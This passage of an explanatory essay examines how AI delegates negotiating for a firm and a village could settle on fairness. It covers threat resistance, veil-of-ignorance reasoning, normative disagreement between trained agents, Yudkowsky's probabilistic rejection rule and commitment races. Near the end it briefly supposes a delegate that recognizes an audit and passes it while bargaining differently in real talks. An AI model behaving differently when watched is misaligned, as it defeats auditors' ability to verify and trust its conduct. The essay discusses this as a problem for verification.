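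Diffractor recognized this problem and so called the property "threat resistance" rather than "threat immunity". In the general version of the rule, a conditional threat can't get the threatener more than the best payoff it could have had without any payment from the victim, so making the threat more painful eventually stops helping. This limit protected the second party in the pie example, but it doesn't protect the village, because a contract can already include any payment the firm might demand. If both sides had perfect conditional threats, the outcome would approach a coin toss over which side gets everything it wants.

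Nearly every threat a delegate is likely to meet will be conditional. If a firm were going to foul the water whatever the village did, the village would have no reason to pay. The theorem still removes the incentive to acquire a general capacity for harm and expect deference for having it, but it does much less about conditional threats such as "sign or else".

### Telling a threat from a refusal to trade

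Ruling out conditional threats too would affect some ordinary trade, which has the same structure. Suppose a baker has a loaf of bread, no use for it, and one customer. The baker can hand it over or throw it away. Without a deal, the baker gets nothing either way, so under the ROSE value the customer pays one cent. If they had bargained before the baking, when the ingredients would have cost $1, the customer would have paid $1.01, which covers the ingredients but leaves the baker almost no profit.

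The village could be in the baker's position. The 65 to 35 split assumed that neither side could commit to the project alone. Suppose instead that the village can give permission on its own, and that the firm then receives the project's 100 units and has no other role except to pay the village. The village can get 10 by refusing, so the ROSE value gives it just over 10 and the firm nearly 90. The coco value would still give the village 35. The ROSE value is meant to protect the village from the firm's ability to harm it, but here it also removes nearly all of the village's bargaining power.

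The village could recover its share by committing to refuse permission unless the firm pays more. But it would then be threatening to turn down a good deal to make the firm worse off, much as the firm does with the water. A homeowner who would fight a burglar also makes a conditional threat, and few people would want their delegate to tell burglars to ignore it.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that the distinction between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome we treat as the default. If the default is that the baker keeps the bread and the village keeps clean water, the baker is offering a benefit and the firm is threatening a harm, but payoffs alone don't determine that default.

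The shared lawn shows what can go wrong without one. With both sprinklers working, the ROSE value gives each neighbour 3. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, that neighbour gets 5 and the other gets 1, so the rule rewards the sabotage that Kalai and Kalai warned about. A delegate could do much the same by letting its principal's permit lapse before the talks. Yet Kalai and Kalai concede that the same payoffs could describe a lawn that belongs to one neighbour, while the other only enjoys the view. In that case, giving the owner 1 and the other neighbour 5 seems reasonable, since it would be odd for the owner to demand money for watering their own grass. To choose between this split and the equal one, a delegate would have to find out who owns the lawn.

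## What would delegates agree to if they did not know whom they served?

Two delegates could avoid some disputes about ownership and threats by agreeing on terms before either knows which side it represents. This is the veil of ignorance, which Harsanyi and Rawls developed separately as a test of moral and political principles. A person who might turn out to be either party has no reason to favor one of them in the terms.

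### Choosing the terms first

Delegates could actually negotiate behind a veil of ignorance. The firm and the village each submit a file describing what they would get from various deals and from no deal. Both delegates read both files and sign an agreement. After signing, each delegate learns by random draw which principal it represents.

When the delegates divide the project's 100 units, each has an even chance of getting either share, so each expects 50 from any division. A delegate that dislikes risk even slightly will prefer an equal split, as will one that wants to make the smaller share as large as possible. The threat to foul the water gains the firm nothing, because it doesn't change which divisions are available. Either principal could still walk away from a bad deal, so with free transfers the veil leads to the same terms as an equal split of the whole, subject to the walk-away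 limit.

People can only pretend to be behind a veil of ignorance. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, notes that someone who uses the veil to settle a question of fairness knows who they are and can't become the other person. An AI delegate's ignorance could be real, because a developer can leave the principal's name out of its instructions. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, an article on deliberate ignorance in people, institutions and machines, also uses the veil as a model for keeping biasing information from decision-makers. But the principals still know who they are when they write their files. If the firm falsely reports a fallback of 60, even delegates who don't know whom they serve will give it 60.

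The designer also has to decide whether the draw is between the two sides, which gives each an even chance, or among individual people. A draw among people would give the village's residents 500 chances and the firm's owners 5, and a risk-averse delegate would then want equal amounts per person.

### Harsanyi's answer and Rawls's

Harsanyi and Rawls disagree when the total depends on how the parties divide it. Suppose the firm can pay the village only through a royalty on the project's earnings, and invests less when the royalty is higher.

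| Royalty | Firm | Village | Average | Worse-off side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Medium | 60 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Low | 84 | 46 | 65 | 46 |

In Harsanyi's version, a person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility. If we treat these payoffs as utilities, a delegate would choose the low royalty, which has the highest average payoff. A delegate that valued each payoff at its square root would make the same choice, and only a very risk-averse one would switch to the medium royalty.

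Rawls's parties don't know the chances of ending up in each position, so they can't calculate an average. Rawls thought they would follow maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible. Under that rule they would choose the medium royalty. In neither version would the parties choose the high royalty, which is the only one that gives both sides the same amount.

Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by maximin. Someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. In the royalty example, a delegate using maximin would still choose the medium royalty even if the low one gave the firm 1,000 and the village 49.9. Rawls could reply that he meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, which shape people's whole lives, not for single contracts. That is a fair defence of Rawls, but it weakens the case for using maximin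 in delegates, which negotiate single contracts.

Otsuka examines another argument that Rawls gave for protecting the worst-off. In this argument, the parties start from equal shares and keep moving as long as both gain. Moving from the high royalty to the medium one helps both, but the village would lose 4 units in the next move, to the low royalty, so the parties should stop. Otsuka objects that Rawls had no good reason to consider the medium royalty first. The low royalty is also better for both sides than equal shares, and the firm would lose 24 units in moving from there back to the medium one. Otsuka still defends Rawls's conclusion on other grounds.

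### Binmore's veil starts from the status quo

Binmore has a different account of what the veil is for. Any group whose members deal with each other repeatedly could settle into many stable arrangements, and it needs some way to choose among them. Binmore thinks fairness evolved for this purpose and the veil grew out of insurance. Two foragers who don't know which of them will come home hungry both have a reason to agree to share food. People later extended this reasoning from "I might be unlucky" to "I might be you".

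Binmore's parties bargain behind the veil, but they measure gains from the status quo. Each party also has a weight, which Binmore calls a social index, that puts the two parties' gains on a common scale. If s₁ and s₂ are the parties' status quo payoffs and w₁ and w₂ their weights, the egalitarian result is the efficient agreement for which

(x − s₁) / w₁ = (y − s₂) / w₂

and the utilitarian result is the agreement that maximizes

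(x − s₁) / w₁ + (y − s₂) / w₂

The result depends on enforcement. If some outside power holds people to whatever they would have agreed to behind the veil, Binmore derives the utilitarian result, as Harsanyi did. If nobody does, the result is egalitarian. The economist Robert Sugden notes, in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, that the theory lets anyone who dislikes the position they end up in demand that the whole exercise be run again. This helps explain why enforcement changes the result.

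Suppose the weights are equal and the parties can choose either gains of 40 and 10 or gains of 20 each. The unequal option has the larger total, but whoever ends up with 10 would prefer a new draw, which offers an even chance of 40 or 10 and so is worth 25 on average. With gains of 20 each, nobody wants a new draw, so only the unequal option needs an enforcer.

A court might enforce an agreement that AI delegates really signed before they learned whom they represented, but it would have no contract to enforce if they only imagined the draw. Delegates for states would usually have no enforcer, which on Binmore's account favours equal gains.

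Equal gains preserve any gap between the parties' starting payoffs, so existing power still affects the outcome. With free transfers and equal weights, the firm and the village again get 65 and 35, or 82.5 and 17.5 if the firm is already polluting the water when the talks begin. A firm that expected its delegate to use this rule would start polluting before the talks.

The starting point also changes who counts as worse off. In the royalty example, the medium royalty was best for the side with the lower payoff. Measured from (40, 10), however, it gives the firm a gain of only 20 and the village a gain of 40. The low royalty gives them gains of 44 and 36, so a delegate maximizing the smaller gain would choose it. The village ends up with less than the firm under both royalties, but its gains look large because it started with only 10.

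Power can also affect the result through the weights. With free transfers and weights of 3 for the firm and 2 for the village, the egalitarian result moves from 65–35 to 70–30. Binmore thinks that people learn these weights by imitating others, and that the weights reflect their society's power structure. The weights don't always favour the powerful, since Binmore also expects people to think it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share. A developer could choose other weights, but Binmore warns that people reject reforms whose results seem unfair by their existing standards.

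Sugden doubts that people use anything like this procedure. At a crossroads, drivers let whoever arrived first go first because they expect others to do the same, without needing to imagine a bargain between strangers. Binmore replies that Rawls and Harsanyi still identified something real about how fairness norms work. Their dispute is about people, and a developer could build a delegate that reasons behind a veil of ignorance even if Sugden is right. But Sugden's example suggests that delegates might coordinate just as well on a much simpler convention.

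### What people choose behind a veil

In the experiment closest to AI delegates, an AI assistant helped people but didn't negotiate for them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three other players, who were really computer programs. The four players' fields ranged from sparse to dense. The participant decided whether the assistant would help the players in the worst fields or maximize the harvest by helping those in the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

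Participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often than those who were not behind it. Their odds were 9.3 times as high in the initial study, which had 239 participants, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in two studies with about 890 participants each. The effect wasn't significant in a study that called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their results only as bar charts. The wording of the options may therefore have prompted some of the concern for the disadvantaged.

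Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drove these choices more than fear of ending up in a bad position. In the initial study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for 6.5 percent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and could easily have cited fairness to explain a choice that also protected them. The veil also affected choices when participants knew that the other players were bots, to whom few people would think they owed fairness. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite. People behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves.

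Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, seem to have found the opposite. In one of their dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes another person off a footbridge into its path. Participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, which gave them five chances in six of living if someone pushed and one in six otherwise. When they then judged the ordinary dilemma, they approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise.

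Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) reports the same result with real money. Participants decided whether $200 should go to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to a charity that would cure two people in India. Those behind the veil imagined a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians, and were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

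To test whether doing the arithmetic was enough to change people's minds, Huang and her colleagues asked 735 people about a driverless car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, and the other imagined a nine in ten chance. Both had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but only the first group had an equal chance of being each person. That group was more willing to sacrifice the passenger.

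These results don't contradict Rawls as much as they seem to. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever happens, so the worst position is equally bad under both choices and maximin doesn't favor either. The same is true of the driverless car, and of the donation if whoever misses out stays blind. These dilemmas test whether the veil makes people more impartial, but they don't show whether impartial people would give up some of the total benefit to help the worst-off.

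Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, criticized the uneven odds in the car study, since someone with nine chances in ten of being a pedestrian has a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. Harsanyi would reply that these are exactly the odds of someone who might be any of the ten people. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias...*, used even odds. They asked whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. In studies of 414 and 1,276 people, imagining an even chance of being either patient increased support for saving the younger one, and older participants, who had opposed it, came to favour it. This case doesn't distinguish Rawls's veil from Harsanyi's either, since both favour the younger patient because dying at 25 is worse than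 dying at 65.

Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, did offer a separate maximin option. They told 239 people in Italy that they might be the passenger in a driverless car or one of three pedestrians, and asked them to choose among three manoeuvres. One gave each pedestrian a 99 percent chance of survival and the passenger 1 percent. The maximin option gave everyone at least 38 percent. When the options listed only chances of survival, as in Rawls's version of the veil, 64 percent chose to save the most people and 33 percent chose maximin. When the options also showed which chance belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian, as in Harsanyi's version, support for maximin rose to 42 percent. Bruno and colleagues had predicted the reverse, but everyone saw the two versions in the same order, so the order could explain the change.

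This conflicts with the findings of Weidinger and colleagues, and the losses under maximin may be part of the reason. In the car study, maximin reduced the average chance of survival from 74.5 percent to 52 percent. In the harvesting game, helping the worst-off meant the group gave up some trees.

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether groups behind a veil would agree unanimously to make the worst-off as well off as possible. According to Weidinger and colleagues' summary, people favoured mixed principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and then aim for a high total. In the royalty example, a delegate following this rule would choose the low royalty if the minimum were 45 and the medium one if it were 48. Negotiators would therefore argue about the minimum, but they would have only that one number to settle.

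### Why keep the terms once the veil lifts?

If the firm's delegate comes back with 50 units and explains that it didn't know whom it was serving, the owners can reply that they knew it was serving them and wanted 65. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to Rawls in 1973, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

Binmore complains that Harsanyi and Rawls each invented an obligation to bind people to an agreement they never made. Harsanyi called it moral commitment and Rawls called it natural duty. A defender can answer that the veil is meant to show which terms are fair, and that people should accept fair terms because they are fair, but this will persuade only a principal who already cares about fairness.

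Some people do seem to stand by a rule they chose behind the veil, at least when little is at stake. After the harvesting game, Weidinger and colleagues assigned participants to new fields and asked which rule they would choose for another, imaginary round. In the largest of the four studies without a live game, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now gain by switching. Of these, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen to maximize the harvest and then landed in a poor field, only 29 percent and 33 percent, respectively, kept theirs. This fits Binmore's view that unequal terms need more enforcement. But the largest possible bonus in the original game was £1.50, so these results are weak evidence about a firm that stands to lose 15 units.

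### Real uncertainty about future power

A selfish firm could still have a reason to accept equal terms if it really didn't know how strong it would be in later deals. Suppose it has to choose a standing rule for all of them. Under one rule, the stronger side gets 65 and the weaker side 35. Under the other, both get 50. If the firm expects to be the weaker side in a fraction p of its deals, the unequal rule gives it an average of

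65(1 − p) + 35p = 65 − 30p

This is less than 50 only if p is more than one half. A risk-neutral firm therefore prefers the equal rule only if it expects to be the weaker side most of the time. If the firm values each payoff at its square root, it prefers the equal rule when

√65 × (1 − p) + √35 × p < √50

which is true when p is above about 46 percent. Risk aversion helps, but not by much.

Threats make the equal rule more attractive, especially if preparing them uses resources. The table shows how often the firm must expect to be the weaker side before it prefers a 50-50 split.

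| Rule that 50 to 50 would replace | Risk-neutral firm | Firm with square-root utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 to 35 | 50% | 46% |
| 82.5 to 17.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 82.5 to 17.5, and the stronger side spends 10 on its threat | 41% | 33% |

In the last row, even a risk-neutral firm that expects to be the stronger side in most of its deals would accept equal terms, because the rule saves it the cost of preparing threats. The square-root figures probably overstate the effect of risk for large firms, because they treat each deal as a separate gamble. A firm with hundreds of small deals can expect its good and bad ones to average out.

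A firm that expects to be the weaker side in only a fifth of its deals would average 59 under the 65–35 rule, so it would reject a rule that gave it 50. It might accept such a rule if it took effect in ten years, when the firm's position is harder to predict. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued similarly in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people can agree on the rules for later decisions because they don't know which side of those decisions they will be on. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules and report results consistent with a model from that book. Their experiment was about voting, though, where the loser of one decision may well win the next, while a village with one piece of land may never be the stronger side. The argument would also be weaker if AI delegates could predict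 their principals' future strength, because there would be less uncertainty to insure against.

### Committing to a policy in advance

Suppose the firm has adopted the equal rule and is then in the stronger position. Keeping to the rule now leaves it 15 units worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an old version of this problem from Hobbes, whose "Foole" thinks it reasonable to break a promise once the other side has kept theirs. The usual reply is that people who expect this behaviour won't make the agreement. If other delegates can inspect the firm's instructions and see that it will drop the rule whenever it is strong, they have no reason to give it 50 when it is weak. The firm does better to fix its delegate's policy in advance and keep to it, provided that it expects to be weak often enough to gain overall.

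Some decision theorists go further with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation, even if it never had a chance to commit to that policy. In Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", from the same year, someone who can reliably predict your behaviour tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they pay you $10,000, but only if you would have paid them $100 on tails. It lands tails, and they ask for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. After the toss, paying simply costs you $100. By the same reasoning, a firm that turns out to be strong should accept 50, because that was the better policy before it knew its strength.

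Critics reply that the coin has already landed, so paying gains nothing. It is also unclear which earlier moment should count for the firm, since this firm never had an even chance of being this village. If its delegate imagines knowing everything except the outcome of the next deal, it already knows that it will probably be strong. If it imagines not knowing whether it serves a firm or a village, it is behind the veil of ignorance again, but only because someone chose to assume that much ignorance.

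The coin story also depends on someone who really would have paid on heads. The firm would likewise need some reason to think that a stronger village would have offered it 50. Delegates that could read each other's instructions might be able to check this, and a firm could then offer equal terms only if the other side had the same policy. That would protect the firm from villages that demand equality only when they are weak, but a firm that is nearly always strong would still lose by agreeing to equal terms.

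A developer that sells delegates to both firms and villages doesn't know which of its customers will be strong in any particular deal, and it could adopt the equal rule before it has any customers at all. Its customers may not share this uncertainty, and those who expect to be strong can buy their delegates from someone else.

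## What happens when two delegates hold different ideas of fairness?

Two delegates can both try to be fair and still fail to agree. Suppose the village's delegate thinks the two sides should split the 100 units equally, while the firm's delegate uses the entitlement baseline that corrects for the diverted stream, which gives the firm 55 and the village 45. Neither is bluffing, and the firm's delegate has already given up the 65 it could have asked for. But if neither concedes, they lose the whole surplus of 50 over a difference of 5 units.

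A delegate's idea of fairness affects the terms only if the delegate is sometimes willing to lose a deal. If other delegates know that the village's delegate will take 45 when it considers 50 fair, they have no reason to offer it 50, and the next one may offer 30.

### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in small learning agents. They were concerned with companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy those systems without first agreeing on norms. They represented an idea of fairness as a welfare function, a formula that gives each outcome a single score for both parties together. For example, the utilitarian function adds the two payoffs, and the egalitarian function takes the smaller one. Normative disagreement arises when agents have learned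 to maximize welfare functions that give their highest scores to different outcomes.

In a simple example, two people want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky gives the higher minimum. A coin toss between the two concerts gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the Nash solution. Each of these three options follows a defensible principle, but two people who follow different principles may end up at different concerts and get nothing.

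Some disputes are easier to settle. If one concert were worth 3 to the first player and 2 to the second, and the other were worth 2 and 3, Stastny and colleagues argue, every impartial welfare function would recommend a fair coin toss. A function is impartial if swapping the two parties' payoffs doesn't change its score. Impartiality also rules out some selfish demands. Suppose the options are (15, 10) and (1, 11), and the second player insists on (1, 11). An impartial function scores (15, 10) the same as (10, 15), which is better for both players than (1, 11), so no impartial function supports the demand. Impartiality can't settle the dispute between the firm and the village, because an equal split and an entitlement baseline are both impartial.

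Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games. Two, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The third was a repeated version of the concert game. The fourth was another coin game, in which the players can collect some coins only by acting together. Always collecting these shared coins gives the highest total but benefits one player more, so a player who cares about equality would sometimes let the other take an extra coin alone.

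One of the two learning methods, LOLA, has no explicit standard of fairness. Each LOLA agent considers how its behavior will affect what the other agent learns. The other method is a form of tit-for-tat in which the agent learns a cooperative policy that maximizes a chosen welfare function, and switches to punishment when the other agent seems to be cheating. Some of these tit-for-tat agents used the utilitarian function, and others used one that subtracts a penalty for inequality.

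When the researchers paired agents that had trained separately, the agents usually cooperated in the two games with one obvious way to cooperate. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they didn't. The table shows the tit-for-tat agents' scores in the second coin game. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the best possible outcome by at least one of the two welfare functions. The rows show one player's welfare function and the columns show the other's.

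| | Utilitarian | Averse to inequality | Accepts either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Averse to inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different norms led to near-total failure in one pairing (0.12) but did little harm when the players swapped norms (0.92). A likely reason is that one player gains less from the shared coins than the other. If that player believes in equality and the other doesn't, the first takes extra coins and the second objects. If they swap norms, each is willing to give the other more than it asks for. So different norms may cause trouble mainly when each norm favors the player who holds it.

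Agents could also mistake a different norm for cheating. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes punished moves that followed a different impartial standard. Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which can switch between welfare functions on a list of acceptable ones. If the other agent seems to be following a different function, a norm-adaptive agent picks again at random from its list, and it punishes only what it still considers cheating. When at least one agent in the pair was norm-adaptive, scores in the coin game ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common.

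But others can exploit this flexibility. If the village's delegate accepts both 50–50 and 55–45, and the firm's delegate accepts only 55–45, the village gets 45. Stastny and colleagues show that this problem is hard to avoid. If each norm is stable, neither side can gain by departing from it while the other side follows it. The firm therefore can't get more than 50 from a village that follows the 50–50 norm, because it would then gain by breaking that norm. Likewise, the village can't get more than 45 from a firm that follows the 55–45 norm. Without changing norms, the two delegates can do no better than 50 for the firm and 45 for the village, which wastes 5 units. A delegate that makes more deals than this limit allows has to let someone exploit it.

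These agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real delegates often won't. Stastny and colleagues suggested that later agents could learn to discuss which principles to use. Much of the later work on bargaining at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization where several of these researchers worked, has been theoretical. It deals with how AI systems might make commitments and limit the damage when talks fail.

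### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers what a responder should do if it thinks $5 each is fair. If it rejects everything below $5, both players get nothing even when the proposer thinks $4.99 is fair and offers that. If it accepts everything, proposers who know this will offer very little. Yudkowsky suggests that the responder accept a low offer with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than a fair offer would. The responder might accept $4 with a probability of 83 percent, which gives the proposer an average of $4.98 and the responder $3.32.

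Suppose the firm claims 60 units out of 100, the village thinks 50 is fair, and for the moment neither has a fallback. The village accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the firm expects slightly less than 50. The village gets 40 about five times in six, or about 33.3 on average. Compared with an equal split, the firm loses almost nothing and the village loses about 16.7. The village also expects about 6.7 less than if it always accepted. It takes this loss to give the firm no reason to claim 60, and it avoids the loss entirely if the firm responds to that incentive.

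The calculation changes when the firm can make 40 elsewhere, because a refusal then costs it less. The village has to keep its probability of accepting just below

(fair share − fallback) / (claim − fallback)

where all three amounts are the firm's. For a claim of 60, this is 10/20, so the village has to refuse slightly more than half the time. In every row of the table, the firm expects just under 50.

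| Firm's claim | Village accepts (no fallbacks) | Village expects | Village accepts (fallbacks of 40 and 10) | Village expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 98% | 48.0 | 91% | 45.5 |
| 55 | 91% | 40.9 | 67% | 33.3 |
| 60 | 83% | 33.3 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 80 | 63% | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |

Yudkowsky wanted small differences over fairness to waste little. They do when there are no fallbacks, since a dispute over 1 unit then wastes about 2 units on average. With fallbacks of 40 and 10, the same dispute wastes 4.5 units, and the original one between 50–50 and 55–45 wastes 16.7. That is much better than losing 50, but still a large loss for a disagreement over 5.

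The amount wasted also depends on who makes the final claim. If the village claims 50 and the firm thinks the village deserves 45, the firm can deter the claim by refusing it just over one time in eight, because the village has so much to lose. This wastes only 6.3 units on average. Two delegates who expected to disagree could therefore waste much less by letting the side with the weaker fallback make the final claim, although here the firm would expect to get 48.75 instead of nearly 50.

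In Yudkowsky's earlier version, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), a party could accept unfair terms without leaving the decision to chance, as long as the other side also did worse than it would have under terms the accepting party considered fair. The village might accept 44, for example, if the firm took only 49 and they threw the other 7 away. In the discussion of that post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each party what the other thinks it deserves. This gives the firm 50 and the village 45, which is the limit that Stastny and colleagues later described.

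Armstrong's scheme wastes less, but a commenter noticed that a party's own claim has no effect on what it receives, so it loses nothing by claiming too much. If the firm said that it deserved 90, it would still get 50, and the village would get 10. A firm with even a slight wish to hurt the village would do this. Under Yudkowsky's version, a more extreme claim leaves the claimant slightly worse off, which is why the probabilities have to be slightly lower than those that would make it indifferent. Some waste seems unavoidable, since Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining rule can both reach the Pareto frontier and give the parties no incentive to lie about their utility functions. Yudkowsky was responding to that proof.

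### Norms that suit the people who hold them

A delegate could adopt a norm because it is profitable. The firm's owners might favor entitlements when they own the land and equality when they don't. Yudkowsky's rule handles this well, up to a point, because the village's delegate doesn't have to work out whether the firm's delegate is sincere. A claim of 60 earns the firm slightly less than 50 either way.

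The rule enforces whatever its user considers fair, such as an equal split or the ROSE value. If the village's delegate decided that the village deserved 55, it would accept an equal split slightly less than half the time. A firm's delegate that cared only about its own payoff would then do best to offer 55. The village can therefore profit from its own convenient beliefs about fairness, even though the same rule protects it from the firm's. If both delegates use the rule and both have convenient beliefs, each thinks it is resisting exploitation by the other.

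Yudkowsky hopes that fairness will act as a focal point. Claiming more than others think you deserve gets you nothing, and believing that you deserve less gets you less, so everyone has a reason to hold the common view. This is a good argument for keeping a common view that already exists, but it doesn't explain how delegates from different developers would come to have one. People raised in different places often don't. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* cites a study of the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent of the total. Western university students usually averaged between 42 and 48 percent.

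The rule also requires more rejections if some delegates don't use it. Suppose one village in five always accepts a claim of 60, and the firm can't tell which villages these are. If the others accept half the time, the firm averages 52 by claiming 60, so the claim is profitable. The other villages would have to cut their acceptance rate to just under 37.5 percent to make it unprofitable. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the ultimatum game and suggests that it may help explain why people reject low offers more often than the rule requires. In one set of experimental results, responders accepted $3 out of $10 only 45 percent of the time, although they could have accepted about 71 percent of the time and still made such offers unprofitable.

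A firm might also make its claim before it knows how the village's delegate will respond. If it expects most villages to give in, it can reasonably commit to 60 and accept the risk that some deals will fail. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that intelligent agents will always avoid destructive conflict, partly because a conflict everyone regrets afterwards may have been a gamble worth taking beforehand. DiGiovanni also sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to settle on bargaining procedures similar enough for their ideas of a fair demand to be compatible.

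The village's rule does poorly against a firm that has already committed itself. Suppose the firm has promised to foul the water unless it gets 82.5 units, and that without a deal the firm gets 35 and the village gets −30. To keep the firm's average below 50, the village can accept only about 32 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is then −15, compared with 17.5 if it always gave in. Refusing is worthwhile only if it deters enough firms from making the threat, which requires them to know about the rule beforehand.

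### When to fix a norm, and how to prove it

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, makes this timing explicit. Two AI agents interact in two phases, before and after a time T. Before T, each can make binding commitments about its program, the procedure it will use to bargain. T is the first moment when each knows which program the other has committed to. After T, the agents state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If the demands are incompatible, as when one agent has locked in a demand for 50 percent and the other for 70 percent, each does what it said it would do if the talks failed.

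Programs can react to each other. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Yudkowsky's rule could also be part of a program. A delegate has to commit to such a rule before T, and preferably before the other side has chosen its program, because the rule can't deter a claim that the other side has already committed to.

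This suggests committing as early as possible, but a delegate that commits to an equal split before it knows about the stream can't take the stream into account later. DiGiovanni therefore allows for partial commitments, which rule out some programs and let the agent choose among the rest once it has learned more. An agent can also refuse to find out what the other side has committed to. If the firm knows that the village's delegate won't look at the firm's commitments, committing to an extreme demand won't pressure the village. But the firm's delegate can refuse to look as well, and then neither side can adjust to the other.

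Even agents that check each other's commitments can fail to reach a deal if checking takes time. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have promised to drop its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible. But each might make its demand unconditional to keep the other from exploiting such a promise by demanding more.

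DiGiovanni's model therefore doesn't assume that agents will coordinate on a cooperative bargaining solution or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments before T. For simplicity, it does assume that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact, so reputation plays no explicit part. It also leaves out the choices of human developers, which matter a great deal for delegates because a developer may well decide what its delegates consider fair.

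One of DiGiovanni's examples of a partial commitment is to put strong norms of impartiality into an auditable model specification. A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI system should behave. If the developer published it and let outsiders check that its delegates followed it, other delegates would know something, before any talks began, about how the developer's delegates would bargain.

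An auditor could test a delegate for impartiality by giving it the same case twice, once as the firm's representative and once as the village's. A delegate that uses the entitlement baseline should ask for 55 when it represents the firm and 45 when it represents the village. One that asks for 55 for the firm but an equal split for the village is choosing its norms to suit its client. This test would catch many convenient beliefs about fairness without anyone having to decide which norm is right.

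Passing the test would prove little if the delegate could recognize an audit, or if its principal could add private instructions afterwards. The other side would need evidence that the delegate in the talks is the one the auditor examined and that nothing has overridden its norms. DiGiovanni mentions interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside an AI model, as one way to make commitments verifiable.

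Even if both delegates were verified as impartial, the firm and the village would still be 5 units apart. A delegate that always splits the whole equally passes the test, and so does one that always starts from entitlements. To close the gap, developers would have to agree on a more specific norm, or at least on overlapping lists of acceptable norms and a way to choose among them.

Torges explains why it may be unwise to let the delegates choose the fairness norm themselves. Any norm they choose will favor one of them, so choosing it is another bargaining problem. They could first agree on a procedure for choosing, but they would have to bargain over that too. Torges thinks developers are better placed to choose because they know less about which norm will benefit them, which resembles a veil of ignorance. Developers could coordinate on how they train their systems, or a third party could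 supply a bargaining module that all of them use. Torges doesn't think success is guaranteed. A developer that sells mostly to large firms would probably know quite well which norm its customers preferred.

### Making disagreement less costly

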